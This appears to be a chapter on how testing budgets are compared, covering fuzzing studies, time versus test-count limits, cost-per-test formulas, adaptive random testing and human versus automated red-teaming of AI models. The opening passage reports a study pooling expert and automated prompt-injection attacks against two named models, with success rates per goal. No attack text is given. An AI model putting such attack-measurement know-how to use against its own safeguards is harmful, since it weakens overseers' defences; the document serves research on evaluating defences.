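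A developer whose product will face many attackers needs to know whether any of them can succeed. *The Attacker Moves Second* argues that a defence should be judged against the strongest possible attacker, without an artificial limit on computing. That justifies counting one success by any attacker, but the rule has to apply to machines as well as people. Attackers can also share what they find, so one person's discovery may soon be available to everyone.

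*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence against prompt injection by pooling attacks from seven experts and two automated methods, then trying every attack on every model. The experts' 144 hours of work cost about $20,000 and produced 2,894 attacks, of which 386 worked on at least one model. A goal counted as achieved if any attack succeeded.

On OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini without the defence, the experts' attacks achieved 47.6% of the goals and the full pool 83.3%. The experts' figure covers 42 goals and the pool's covers 45, but three extra goals can't account for a gap of 36 points. On Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, both figures were 14.3%, so the automated attacks added nothing, perhaps because neither automated method had trained or searched against that model. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a pool can do better than its strongest member because different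 attacks succeed on different goals. The pooled figure estimates how exposed a model is to all the attackers combined, and it can't be used to rank the people and machines in the pool.

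## Elapsed time and machine time: what fuzzing research learned

The amount of testing that fits into an hour depends on the equipment, so giving a person, a crowd and a program the same time limit may not make their budgets equal. Comparisons of fuzzers show how much this matters. They are simpler than comparisons of people with machines because both sides are programs that can be rerun from scratch as often as the computing budget allows.

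A fuzzer that runs 1,000 tests per second on one processor core completes 36 million tests in ten hours. Ten cores would complete the same number in one hour of elapsed time, but would still use ten hours of machine time. A more elaborate fuzzer might run only 50 tests per second, or 1.8 million in the same ten hours of machine time.

Two fuzzers that run for the same number of hours on different hardware therefore don't necessarily have the same budget. If each runs for 24 hours, one on a single core and the other on four, the first uses 24 hours of machine time and the second uses 96. Counting machine time corrects for the number of cores, but not for their speed. It also doesn't provide a way to convert time on an ordinary processor into time on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models.

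### A lead that reversed between 6 and 24 hours

Much of the later work on this problem builds on *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018), which examined 32 papers that proposed better fuzzers and found problems with the experiments in every one. Klees and colleagues then ran their own experiments, using more than 50,000 CPU hours, to see whether such problems could change a result.

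Time limits were one problem. The limits generally ranged from an hour to several weeks, and most of the papers gave no reason for their choice. Eleven papers used limits of six hours or less for at least some experiments.

Klees and colleagues compared AFL, a widely used fuzzer, with AFLFast, a modified version that its developers had reported to be better. Both fuzzers start from sample files called seeds, alter them at random and run the program being tested on the results. When an altered file reaches a part of the program that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further. Klees and colleagues counted the crashing inputs that each fuzzer found.

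One of the target programs was nm, which lists the names used in compiled code. After six hours, with three real files as seeds, the median AFLFast run had found 4 crashing inputs and the median AFL run none. After 24 hours AFL had found 14 and AFLFast 8. Both differences were statistically significant, so a researcher who stopped after six hours would have recommended AFLFast, and one who waited a day would have recommended AFL. (The paper's introduction names the two fuzzers the other way round, but its graph and detailed results agree with the figures here.)

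After 13 hours on gif2png, an image converter, AFL had found no crashing inputs and AFLFast had found nearly 40. By 24 hours AFL had found 39 and AFLFast 52, a difference that could be due to chance even with 30 runs of each fuzzer. Klees and colleagues attribute such jumps to bugs clustering in certain parts of a program. A fuzzer finds none of the bugs in a cluster until it reaches that part of the program, and may then find many crashes in a few hours.

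These are counts of crashing inputs, many of which may come from the same bug. Klees and colleagues accept that the swings might be smaller if they had counted bugs instead, though the swings might also be larger. Until someone counts the bugs, they think the results are worrying enough to justify longer runs.

They advise running each fuzzer for at least 24 hours and plotting its results over time. The plot also shows the six-hour result, so it remains useful to a developer who tests new code overnight, for whom a short limit can be right. Even 24 hours is not always enough. Skyfire, one of the fuzzers in the 32 papers, took several days to show its advantage over AFL.

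A single number can't replace the graph. Klees and colleagues considered the area under the curve, which is larger when a fuzzer finds crashes early. They point out that it can be larger for a fuzzer that finds five crashes at a steady pace than for one that finds ten at the last moment.

### Repeated runs

Fuzzers choose their changes at random, so two runs of the same fuzzer can give different results. In another test on nm, this time with an empty file as the seed, one AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run found about 800. Someone who saw only those two runs would conclude that AFL finds more crashing inputs, but over 30 runs the median was 448 for AFL and 1,239 for AFLFast.

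Of the 32 papers, 17 did not give the number of runs, and Klees and colleagues infer that each was based on a single run. The other 15 compared averages without testing statistically whether the difference could be due to chance.

The choice of seed mattered as much as the time limit. When Klees and colleagues replaced the empty file with one small valid program, AFLFast's large lead on nm disappeared, and the two fuzzers' medians after 24 hours were 23 and 24. They therefore recommend repeating every run and trying several kinds of seed, including an empty file.

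Thirty runs of 24 hours take 720 hours of machine time for one fuzzer on one program with one set of seeds. Thirty cores running in parallel can finish them in a day. Comparing two fuzzers on ten programs takes 14,400 hours of machine time, or more than a year and a half on a single core, and each additional set of seeds adds another 14,400 hours.

### How far researchers followed the advice

To see what had changed, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) randomly chose 150 of 289 fuzzing papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2023 and reviewed them in *SoK*.

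| Practice | Papers out of 150 |
|---|---|
| At least one experiment of 24 hours | 84 |
| At least one experiment under 23 hours | 40 |
| Fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment | 83 |
| No statistical test | 94 |
| No measure of uncertainty, such as a range around the average | 109 |

Fuzzing researchers followed the advice on time limits more closely than the advice on statistics. In the earlier survey, 10 of the 32 papers used a 24-hour limit, compared with more than half in the new one. No papers in the earlier survey used statistical tests, while 55 in the new one did, but 22 of those applied the test to five runs or fewer.

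A test on so few runs may be unable to detect any difference between the fuzzers. The usual test, Mann-Whitney, ranks the runs from both fuzzers together and checks whether one fuzzer's runs tend to rank higher. With three runs each, the ranks can be divided between the fuzzers in 20 ways, all equally likely if the fuzzers are equally good. In two of the 20, one fuzzer gets the top three ranks. Even that result has a 10% chance of happening by luck, so the test can never meet the usual 5% threshold.

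Schloegel and colleagues also checked whether the fuzzers in each paper had equal computing resources. They did in 111 papers. Another 23 papers described the resources too vaguely to tell, and eight had no comparison. The remaining eight gave one side more. Four of these let the new fuzzer analyse the program or prepare its seeds before the clock started, and two gave the fuzzers different numbers of cores. One gave extra resources to an existing fuzzer, which made the test harder for the new one. The last gave every fuzzer the same number of tests instead of the same time, which Schloegel and colleagues count as unfair because it helps slow fuzzers.

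Eight in 150 is a small share, but it includes only the cases a reader could detect. In 38 papers, the authors didn't state how many cores they used.

Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce results from eight papers. One presented EcoFuzz, a fuzzer designed to find more paths through a program with fewer tests. Its developers had plotted paths found against tests run, and EcoFuzz was well ahead. Schloegel and colleagues plotted branches of code reached against time for three of the programs on which it had done best. EcoFuzz trailed the older fuzzers, except on one program where it roughly matched AFLFast. It's unclear how much of the reversal came from switching from tests to hours, because the measure of success also changed from paths to branches. EcoFuzz's developers replied that they had set out to optimise paths per test, not branches per hour.

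A short time limit isn't always the reason a result fails to replicate. The original evaluation of DARWIN, another fuzzer, ran for six hours and reported that it had the highest median coverage (the amount of a program's code reached) on 15 of 19 programs. In a 24-hour repeat, DARWIN had a statistically significant lead on 4 of 18. But the original six-hour results didn't reproduce either, so the longer limit can't explain the difference.

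The review keeps 24 hours as the minimum run time and recommends longer runs if the fuzzers are still making progress at the end. It recommends at least ten runs, and many more when the lead is small. It also recommends describing the hardware in full and using statistical tests that reshuffle or resample the data, because these work better with small samples.

### Equal hours in a slow mode

A comparison that gives two fuzzers the same processor and the same 24 hours can still be unfair if the settings waste more of one fuzzer's time. This problem came up in a re-examination of neural program smoothing. In this technique, a neural network learns to predict which parts of a program an input will reach, and the fuzzer uses the network to choose which bytes of the input to change. Papers on the technique had reported large gains over standard fuzzers.

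*Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller, 2023) compared six fuzzers on 23 programs, running each fuzzer on each program 30 times for 24 hours. The runs took 4,140 days of CPU time, or over 11 years. Three of the fuzzers used neural program smoothing and also needed a GPU, which added more than 5.5 years of GPU time.

The comparison did not reproduce the earlier gains. AFL reached more code than Neuzz, the original neural fuzzer, on 20 of the 23 programs. AFL++, a faster successor to AFL, did best overall. Neuzz's developers have since disputed the comparison, blaming errors in how their fuzzer was run.

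Nicolae and colleagues give throughput as part of the explanation. Earlier studies seem to have run every fuzzer in a mode that writes each input to a file and restarts the program to read it. Modern fuzzers can instead keep the program running and pass inputs through memory, which allows 2 to 20 times as many tests per second. Even when every fuzzer uses the slow mode, it hurts a fuzzer whose main strength is speed more than a neural fuzzer that already spends much of its time on calculation.

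Nicolae and colleagues measured the effect on four programs. In the slow mode, AFL++ lost 56% to 84% of its coverage, while Neuzz lost 3% to 9% on three programs and 44% on the fourth. On libjpeg, an image library, AFL++ had reached an average of 3,058 edges (steps from one block of code to the next) and Neuzz 2,647. If the measured losses of 55.7% and 8.9% apply to these averages, AFL++ would drop to about 1,355 and Neuzz to about 2,411, so changing how inputs reach the program would reverse their ranking.

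The slow mode doesn't fully explain the lead over AFL that the neural fuzzers' developers reported. It barely reduced the older AFL's performance on three of the four programs, and even in that mode Nicolae and colleagues couldn't reproduce the lead. The developers had also left AFL++ out of their comparisons. Nicolae and colleagues found that the network mostly predicted the same coverage for every input and missed the rarely reached code that is most important for a fuzzer to find.

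The neural fuzzers had extra GPUs and still usually lost, so the unequal budgets strengthen the conclusion. Without a GPU, they did slightly worse in nine of twelve comparisons. Unequal budgets are a much more serious problem when the side with more resources wins.

### Tests or hours for fuzzers that use language models

Newer fuzzers use a language model to write the test inputs. These inputs can be complicated and realistic, but each takes far longer to generate than a random change to an existing file. Researchers disagree about whether to limit such fuzzers by time or by number of tests.

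*OBsmith* (Jiang, Zhu and Khurshid, 2026) compared fuzzers by giving each the same number of tests. OBsmith looks for errors in JavaScript obfuscators, which are meant to make a program hard for people to read without changing its behaviour. Language models wrote 600 program templates, and each was filled in five times to produce 3,000 programs. Five existing fuzzers were also limited to 3,000 programs each. OBsmith found 11 bugs. According to the paper's text, the other fuzzers found none of them, but in its results table at least one fuzzer found three of the 11.

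Jiang and colleagues call a time limit "inherently unfair" for this comparison. The time a language model takes to answer varies with the prompt, the amount of reasoning it does and the load on the server. The same method could score worse when the server is busy, or better on faster chips, without any change in the quality of its tests. A limit on the number of tests removes that variation and is easier for others to reproduce. It also measures how much each input achieves, which is what a researcher studying the inputs needs.

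The 2024 review's objection to this kind of limit also applies here, since 3,000 tests is very few for a fuzzer that makes small random changes. Based on the running times Jiang and colleagues report, executing a program and its seven obfuscated versions takes about 0.36 seconds. All 3,000 tests would take about 18 minutes on one core, plus the time for obfuscation, which the paper doesn't give. The limit may therefore have stopped the standard fuzzers very early in a run that normally lasts a day. The experiment can't show whether more time would have helped them, but it might not have helped much, since they were designed to find faults in the software that runs JavaScript, not in obfuscators.

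*FUNFUZZ* (Rodríguez Béjar, Romera Paredes and Hernández-Ramos, 2026) reports results under both limits. Its fuzzer, FunFuzz, uses a language model to write programs that might crash a compiler, the software that turns source code into something a computer can run. The paper compares FunFuzz with Fuzz4All, which also uses a language model, and Kitten, which rapidly changes programs from a prepared collection. The table gives the results for the C language on two compilers, GCC and Clang. The failures are totals over three 24-hour runs, and the other figures are averages per run.

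| | FunFuzz | Kitten | Fuzz4All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs tested in 24 hours | 252,283 | 857,567 | 238,222 |
| Share that were valid | 47% | 17% | 43% |
| Lines of GCC's code reached | 329,905 | 316,900 | 292,872 |
| Distinct failures in GCC | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Distinct failures in Clang | 24 | 26 | 14 |

Kitten tested 3.4 times as many programs as FunFuzz, but most of Kitten's were invalid. The ratio falls to about 1.2 if only valid programs count. Excluding all invalid programs would also be wrong, because an invalid program can still expose a fault in the compiler. Anyone setting a limit on the number of tests therefore needs to define what counts as one test first.

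FunFuzz leads Kitten on coverage whether the limit is in tests or hours, though Kitten found slightly more failures in Clang. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues did not include Kitten in their comparison at equal numbers of tests, but their figures imply the coverage result. After 238,222 programs, FunFuzz had already reached 328,188 lines of GCC, more than Kitten reached with 857,567 programs. Total coverage can't fall as tests are added, so Kitten must also have been behind at 238,222 programs. The same reasoning applies to coverage of Clang.

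Reporting both limits also helps separate better tests from faster testing. In C++, FunFuzz reached 31% more of GCC's code than Fuzz4All in 24 hours, but only 14% more when both had tested 91,561 programs. More than half of the 24-hour lead came from FunFuzz testing more programs (225,854 in total).

Neither limit makes the hardware equal. FunFuzz and Fuzz4All used a server with an Nvidia A100, an expensive GPU for AI work, while Kitten ran entirely on a laptop. Each configuration also had only three runs, too few for the Mann-Whitney test to confirm any difference, so the lead of 26 failures to 24 in Clang could easily be due to chance.

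The 24-hour result is useful to someone who already has the GPU server and wants to test a compiler by tomorrow, but finding out whether a language model writes better tests requires the result for equal numbers of tests. Automated red teaming involves the same choice between limiting time and limiting the number of tests, because the attacker is often a language model whose speed depends on the server it runs on.

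### What more machines buy

If one side had less hardware, readers may ask how much better it would have done with more. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied this with two fuzzers, nearly 300 programs and more than four years of CPU time. They found that twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time. Finding additional bugs in the same time takes far more machines, because each new bug multiplies the number required. If doubling the machines yields one extra bug in 24 hours, finding ten extra bugs in that time takes 1,024 times as many machines.

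*Fuzzing* (Reid, 2020), a short summary of the paper, quotes its comparison of finding bugs to collecting baseball cards, where the first few are easy to find and each new one is harder. An invented example shows why both findings can be true. Suppose a program has three bugs, which random inputs trigger on average once in a million, once in 10 million and once in 100 million tests. At 1,000 tests per second, the average waits are about 17 minutes, 2.8 hours and 28 hours. A machine that runs for eight hours has a 94% chance of finding the one-in-10-million bug, but only a 25% chance of finding the rarest. Ten machines cut every wait to a tenth and raise the chance of finding the rarest bug to 94%. A one-in-a-billion bug would need a hundred machines for the same chance in eight hours.

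Unequal hardware therefore distorts comparisons of time to first success much more than comparisons of total bugs found. Doubling one side's machines roughly halves its time to find a given bug, but adds only a fixed number of bugs to its total. Even a small lead in total bugs may take many more machines to close. If each doubling adds one bug, a fuzzer that finds 10 bugs would need four times as many machines to match a rival that finds 12.

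The same pattern makes it less likely that hardware alone explains FunFuzz's lead over Kitten on coverage. Kitten's progress slowed well before the 24 hours were up, so several more laptops might have added little.

Böhme and Falk simulated extra machines by taking records of ordinary runs and dividing the times by two, four, eight and so on, as if the fuzzer had worked that much faster. This assumes that machines share every discovery at once and never duplicate work, so Böhme and Falk describe their cost estimate as a lower bound. The pattern also describes averages over many runs. A single run can find nothing for 13 hours and then make rapid progress, as AFL did on gif2png.

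Real parallel runs can do much worse. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues ran five separate copies of Fuzz4All at once, with no sharing between them. In C++, the five copies tested about twice as many programs as a single copy and reached 15% more of GCC's code. In C, they tested only 5% more programs and together reached 12% less code than the single copy. The researchers attribute this to the copies duplicating each other's work.

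Böhme and Falk's result applies to one fuzzer that keeps using the same strategy. A different fuzzer may easily find what the original would need thousands of machines to reach. In the tests on GCC, for example, FunFuzz found many failures that neither Kitten nor Fuzz4All did. An evaluator who can afford twice as many machines may find more by running a second method on half of them.

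## Cost per test: when a cleverer method earns back its overhead

Whether a slow, clever method beats a fast, simple one depends mainly on two numbers. One is the chance p that a single test makes the target fail. The other is the time t that each test takes, including the time spent choosing it. A method needs 1/p tests on average to find its first failure, so the expected time is

t/p.

Suppose random testing has a p of 0.00001 and takes 0.01 seconds per test. It needs 100,000 tests on average, which take 1,000 seconds. A guided method has a p of 0.0001 but takes 0.2 seconds per test, because it analyses the program before choosing each input. It needs 10,000 tests on average, which take 2,000 seconds. The guided method is ten times as likely to succeed on each test, but each test takes twenty times as long, so it is half as fast overall. It would break even at 0.1 seconds per test. In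 general, a guided method is faster overall only if it increases p by a larger factor than it increases the time per test.

The target's own speed matters too, because both methods have to run it. Let r be the time to run one test, h the extra time the guided method spends choosing it, and g the gain in p. If random choice takes almost no time, the guided method wins when

h < (g − 1) × r.

In the example, g is 10 and h is 0.19 seconds, so the guided method takes less total time on average for any target that takes more than about 0.02 seconds to run. On a target that takes one second, random testing would need almost 28 hours on average, and the guided method would need 3.3 hours.

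Like the formula for success within k tries, these assume independent tests and a constant p, but they also assume a constant t. If these assumptions hold, the method with the lower t/p is more likely to succeed by any deadline after the first few tests. In the example, random testing has a 63% chance of finding a failure within 1,000 seconds, and the guided method has a 39% chance. The cost curves can cross only if there is a setup cost or one of the assumptions fails.

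In practice the assumptions often fail. A method that learns from earlier tests has a rising p, and its t grows if it compares each new test with all the old ones. If exactly one of 100,000 inputs fails, random testing with repeats needs 100,000 tests on average to find it, but a search that never repeats an input needs about 50,000. Also, t/p covers only the first failure, and a method that finds one quickly may then keep finding the same one.

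### Random against systematic testing

In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) compare random testing with an idealised systematic method. They divide a program's possible inputs into regions, so that within each region either every input reveals the same error or none does. Random testing picks any input, so it hits large regions often and may miss small ones. The systematic method tests each region exactly once, in random order, but takes c times as long per test.

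They measure efficiency by the time needed to reach a given level of confidence and by the number of errors found in a fixed time. Confidence is 90%, for example, when the regions tested so far contain 90% of all inputs and no test has failed, which means the program works on at least 90% of its inputs.

In one of their examples, a program has 100 regions of equal size and c is 2. After 80 units of time, random testing has covered 55% of the inputs and systematic testing 40%. Both reach 80% after 160 units. Systematic testing finishes at 200 units, when random testing has reached only about 87% because most of its tests now land in regions it has already covered. Random testing is therefore better for a tester who needs 70% confidence, and systematic testing for one who needs 95%.

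For a confidence level x of about 63% or more, Böhme and Paul prove that random testing should get there first if c is larger than roughly

1 / (2.718 × x × (1 − x)).

At 90% confidence, a systematic test must take less than 4.1 times as long as a random one for the systematic method to be more efficient. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one has to take less than 41. Meeting this limit doesn't guarantee that the systematic method is more efficient, because the real limit is often much lower. With many regions of equal size, it is about 2.6 times, or 26 milliseconds. At 99% confidence the formula gives a limit of 37 times, but in the paper's simulations the systematic method was never more efficient when its tests took more than 7 times as long.

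The formula doesn't include program size, but larger programs usually take longer to analyse. Böhme and Paul therefore conclude that for any method whose analysis time grows with program size, there is a program large enough for random testing to reach the chosen confidence first.

The limit for the second measure depends on the time available, the number of regions and the size of the smallest region that contains an error. The same calculation works for paths through a program. In Böhme and Paul's example, a program has a million paths, and a random input follows the rarest one once in 100 million tries. The tester has an hour, and a random test takes 10 milliseconds. A systematic tool that takes more than about one second per test should cover fewer paths than random testing.

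Systematic testing can be much slower per test and still match random testing when errors lie in tiny regions. In the most uneven simulation, most of the 1,000 regions each contained less than a millionth of the inputs. Random testing found fewer than 3 of the 20 errors in 10,000 tests. A systematic method could take 100 times as long per test and still find as many in the same total time.

Random testing is fast at first and then slows down, so Böhme and Paul propose a hybrid that starts with random testing and switches to systematic testing once the expected wait for a new region is longer than a systematic test takes. With 1,000 equal regions and a c of 2, it should switch when it has covered half of them, after about 693 units of time. The remaining 500 take 1,000 units, bringing the total to 1,693. Systematic testing alone would take 2,000, and random testing alone would take about 7,500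 to reach the last region.

In the simulations, the hybrid did about as well as the better of the two methods, or better than both. The analysis assumes that switching is free and that the tester knows c. In practice the tester would have to measure c and estimate the next wait by fitting a curve to the discoveries so far.

Real systematic tools are less effective than the ideal one because they test some regions twice, miss others and often slow down as the remaining regions get harder to reach. Böhme and Paul therefore expect the limits for real tools to be tighter. But the ideal tool in their model chooses untested regions at random, so a tool that could identify where errors were likely might do better than the limits allow.

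### The dispute over adaptive random testing

Adaptive random testing is a small change to random testing that prompted a long argument about cost. It relies on the observation that inputs which make a program fail are often close together. If a test passes, its neighbours will probably pass too, so the next test should be farther away.

The basic version generates random candidates, usually ten, and runs the one whose nearest already-run test is farthest away. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues, 2019) describes early experiments on 12 programs in which researchers had planted errors. The method needed up to 50% fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure.

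But each test takes more distance calculations than the last. With ten candidates, the second test takes 10 and the thousandth takes 9,990. A run of 1,000 tests needs about 5 million calculations, and a run of 10,000 needs about 500 million. If the method halves the number of tests, g is 2, so choosing a test has to take less time than running one. In a long enough run, choosing will end up taking longer.

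Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, called the method's success "an illusion of effectiveness". They made small automatic changes to 11 programs to produce 3,727 faulty versions, called mutants, and ran nearly ten trillion tests. Part of their analysis used only the 780 mutants that were hardest to detect. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing*, appear to have reused this set, and explain that it excludes any mutant that failed on more than 1% of inputs.

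*Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams* (Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella, 2024) summarises a comparison of random testing and adaptive random testing on a short program that classifies triangles. One mutant failed on about one input in 66,000. The two methods needed similar numbers of tests to expose it, with no statistically significant difference. Random testing took an average of 10.3 milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took 47.7 minutes, roughly 280,000 times as long. Adaptive random testing requires about 22 billion distance calculations for a run of 66,000 tests, whereas running the program itself takes almost no time.

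Arcuri and Briand also asked how slow a program would have to be for the method to save time overall. They assumed the method halves the number of tests, a larger reduction than it achieved on the triangle program. At this failure rate, one run of the program would have to take about 165,000 times as long as calculating one distance.

The failure rate determines how long the run lasts. If one input in 100 fails, the method needs about 50 tests, and the same calculation gives a ratio of only 245. Earlier studies mostly used programs that failed often, so the runs ended before the distance calculations added up. Most of those studies also reported only the number of tests. Both choices made the method look better, and together they hid nearly all of its overhead.

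The method had a small advantage when the number of tests was fixed at between 15 and 50. But 50 random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure as rare as the one in the triangle program, so doubling that chance would help little.

Arcuri and Briand criticised several papers, including one from Bertrand Meyer's group at ETH Zurich. It presented ARTOO, a version of adaptive random testing for object-oriented programs, which needed fewer tests than random testing to find the first fault but took 1.6 times as long. Meyer (2011) replied in *Testing insights* that the paper had reported the extra time openly, twice in bold type. He agreed with the critics on the main point, writing that "what counts is total time".

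Meyer himself objected to the mutants because automatic changes, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, resemble typing errors, while the important faults come from mistakes in a programmer's reasoning. This is a reasonable objection to any estimate of g, since real faults may cluster differently, but it doesn't affect the number of distance calculations, which is the same whatever the fault. ARTOO's tests used real software with real faults, and the method was still slower overall.

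The objection remains hard to settle. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) found that only a small proportion of experiments reported detecting real faults. Studies still most often measured effectiveness by the number of tests before the first failure, although studies of cost-effectiveness most often used the time to first failure.

### Faster versions

Later researchers tried to keep the tests spread out with less calculation. Some versions leave most of the earlier tests out of the comparison, and others store them in an index to find the nearest one faster. Huang and colleagues sort tests into groups of probable neighbours and search only the relevant group. They report that their version takes much less time to find the first failure than the original in every case, and less time than the other fast versions in most cases.

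Even the fastest kind of adaptive random testing doesn't always beat random testing. In simulations where the failing inputs formed a single block, one of the two versions needed far fewer tests than random testing for programs with up to three input variables. With more variables, it needed more tests than random testing. That puts g below 1, so the method would do worse even if choosing a test took no time.

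Biagiola and colleagues removed the distance calculations. Their method keeps a running count of short sequences, such as pairs of adjacent letters, that have appeared in earlier tests, and picks the candidate that would leave the counts spread most evenly over many different sequences. Each candidate needs one calculation, however many tests came before it. With ten candidates and a g of 2, the method saves time overall if the program takes only about ten times as long to run as one of these calculations.

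They tried this on a function that checks whether a string is a palindrome, with a fault that about one input in 1,000 exposes. The function runs in about two millionths of a second, so they also tested a version with a 10-millisecond delay to imitate a slower program. The table gives averages up to the first failure. They did not run the distance method with the delay.

| | Random | Distances | Sequence counts |
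|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, no delay | 985 | 252 | 168 |
| Time, no delay | 0.10 s | 70 s | 0.46 s |
| Time, 10 ms delay | 13.5 s | – | 3.3 s |

Without the delay, the new method needs about a sixth as many tests as random testing, but each test takes 26 times as long, so the method is slower overall. With the delay, each test takes only 1.4 times as long, and the method is four times as fast overall. A delay of a hundredth of a second is enough to reverse the result.

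Biagiola and colleagues report the same reversal for two rarer faults, but those times are hard to trust because their method finished sooner with the delay than without it, which a delay can't cause. Adding 10 milliseconds per test to the times without the delay gives a rough check. By that estimate, their method is still faster for a fault that one input in 10,000 exposes, at about 87 seconds versus 126. For the rarest fault, whose failure rate matches that of the triangle example, it is slower, at about 5,300 seconds versus 3,700.

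The original criticism therefore still holds for fast programs, where even the method with less overhead did worse than random testing at every failure rate. For slower programs, whether the method makes up for its overhead depends on how much it reduces the number of tests. When one input in 100 exposed the fault, counting sequences took more tests than random testing and did worse with or without the delay.

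### Counting tests or hours in search-based testing

Search-based testing has the same problem, since the algorithm needs time to score tests and choose the next one. Its budget can be set in scored tests or in hours, with the same trade-offs as in fuzzing. Only a limit in hours includes the time the algorithm itself takes.

Biagiola and colleagues' second experiment shows the difference on real software. They gave each method eight hours on each of six web applications and repeated every run five times. Coverage here means the share of known steps between pages that the tests reached. The table gives averages over the six applications, using the version of the new method that had the highest coverage.

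| | Random | Distances | Sequence counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to choose a test | 0.02 s | 16.7 s | 0.5 s |
| Time to run a test | 4.2 s | 5.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Tests in eight hours | 3,877 | 1,162 | 3,807 |
| Area under the curve of coverage against tests | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Coverage after eight hours | 83.4% | 82.1% | 86.4% |

The area under the curve is larger when a method reaches coverage in fewer tests. The distance method beats random testing on this measure. After eight hours, however, its coverage is slightly lower, because it spent most of its time computing distances and ran less than a third as many tests. Five runs are too few to draw a firm conclusion from such a small gap, but there is no sign that the better-chosen tests made up for the lost time.

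Counting sequences added only half a second to a test that takes about four seconds. The method also tended to pick shorter tests, which recovered some of that time. A method's choices can therefore change r as well as p, and a count of tests doesn't reflect this either.

The new method did best on the four more complicated applications, and the difference was statistically significant on three. On the two simplest, random testing had the highest average coverage, though not by a significant margin. The paper's abstract reports that the new method reached four times as many unique targets as random testing. That is 1.7 per run against 0.4, in applications with 29 to 212 targets.

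Self-driving systems are an extreme case, because testers often run them in a simulator and one simulation can take minutes. Suppose a simulated drive takes 60 seconds and a search algorithm takes 2 seconds to choose the next road. The search makes each test about 3% slower, so it saves time overall if it reduces the number of simulations by even 4%. The same method will then nearly always do better, whether the comparison limits the number of tests or the number of hours.

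Test counts and running time can still disagree if the search does time-consuming work outside the main simulator. Suppose it screens 100 candidate roads in a simplified simulator, at one second each, before running the best one in full for 60 seconds. Each scored test now takes 160 seconds. If screening doubles the chance of finding a failure, the search needs half as many full simulations as random testing but a third more time. A search that is good at causing crashes will also fit more tests into an hour, because a drive that crashes after ten seconds takes much less time than one that runs for the full minute.

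Reporting the time spent choosing tests separately from the time spent running them avoids much of this difficulty. A reader whose target is ten times slower can then use the right value of r in the condition and see whether the result changes.

### A thoughtful person and a fast machine

The condition also applies when a person and a machine test an AI model. In the earlier example, a person took three hours to write 20 queries, or nine minutes each, and each query had a 5% chance of success. The machine sent one query per second, each with a 0.2% chance. The person's expected time to a first success is three hours, and the machine's is a little over eight minutes. The person's queries are 25 times as likely to succeed but take 540 times as long. To match the machine's expected time, the person would have to write a query every 25 seconds.

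This changes if the target is slower, such as an AI agent that works for ten minutes on each query. The person then needs 19 minutes per query and the machine about ten, so the slowdown is less than a factor of 2, while the gain is still a factor of 25. The person's expected time is a little over six hours and the machine's is about 83. The machine could catch up in elapsed time by testing 14 copies of the agent at once, but someone would have to pay to run them.

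The comparison can also favour the person when the machine is very unlikely to achieve some of the goals. Suppose the target is fast again, and the machine's chance per query is 0.2% on half the goals and 0.001% on the other half, while the person's is 5% on all of them. The machine takes about eight minutes on an easy goal and 28 hours on a hard one, for an average of 14 hours, while the person averages three hours.

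The formula has to be applied to each goal separately before the times are averaged. Averaging the machine's two chances first would give about 0.1% and an expected time of 17 minutes, leading to the wrong conclusion that the machine is much faster.

With goals like these, the best plan resembles Böhme and Paul's hybrid. The machine tries each goal first, and the person takes over once the machine has failed for long enough that the goal is probably hard. If an hour of the machine's time counts the same as an hour of the person's, it is best to switch after about 26 minutes. For 100 goals, half of them hard, that takes about 28 hours of the machine's time and 154 of the person's, compared with 300 hours for the person alone. If the person's time is more expensive than the machine's, the machine should try for longer.

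## Expert hours, and how results change as the time limit grows

In the previous example, the person had the same chance of success with every query. Real people take time to understand a target, get better as they learn about it, and eventually tire or run out of ideas. But a total of expert hours counts every hour equally.

Counting expert hours also treats all experts as equal. A tester who has spent a month with a chatbot can make progress in the first ten minutes of a study, but the count leaves out that month. Testers paid for each failure they find have more reason to keep trying than testers paid by the hour. AI tools make the count even harder. A researcher who spends an hour setting up a coding agent and lets it run overnight records one expert hour, which omits the night of computing.

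### Defects found per staff-hour

Software engineers have measured results per hour of human work for decades. *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) collected figures from 68 papers. The table covers testing (running a program to see whether it fails) and inspection (reading the code or the design documents).

| Defects found per staff-hour | Lowest | Median | Mean | Highest |
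|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 0.04 | 1.5 | 1.26 | 2.47 |
| Inspection | 0.16 | 1.18 | 1.87 | 6 |

The highest rate is about 60 times the lowest for testing and almost 40 times for inspection. Differences in skill are only one possible reason, because the studies also used different programs with different numbers of defects. Wagner gave every figure equal weight, whether it came from one experiment or was already an average, because the sample sizes were often unknown. These ranges are too wide for anyone to estimate what a team found from the hours it worked.

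Inspection finds more defects per hour than testing when the comparison uses means, but fewer when it uses medians. The result also depends on whether the hours include removing the defects. After a test fails, someone still has to locate the fault, while a person reading the code usually sees it directly. The median time to remove a defect is 4.95 staff-hours after testing and 1.2 after inspection. At the median rates, finding a defect takes about 40 minutes by testing and 51 minutes by inspection, but finding and removing it takes about 5.6 hours by testing and 2 hours by inspection. Part of the difference comes from inspecting designs before the code is written, when mistakes take less work to correct.

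### Why people and machines have different cost curves

An hourly rate can be misleading because the tenth hour may produce more or less than the first. A machine can start within seconds and try the standard approaches quickly, so it often gets much of its result early and then starts repeating itself. A person may spend the first hour reading documentation and getting the equipment to work, and only later benefit from what they have learned.

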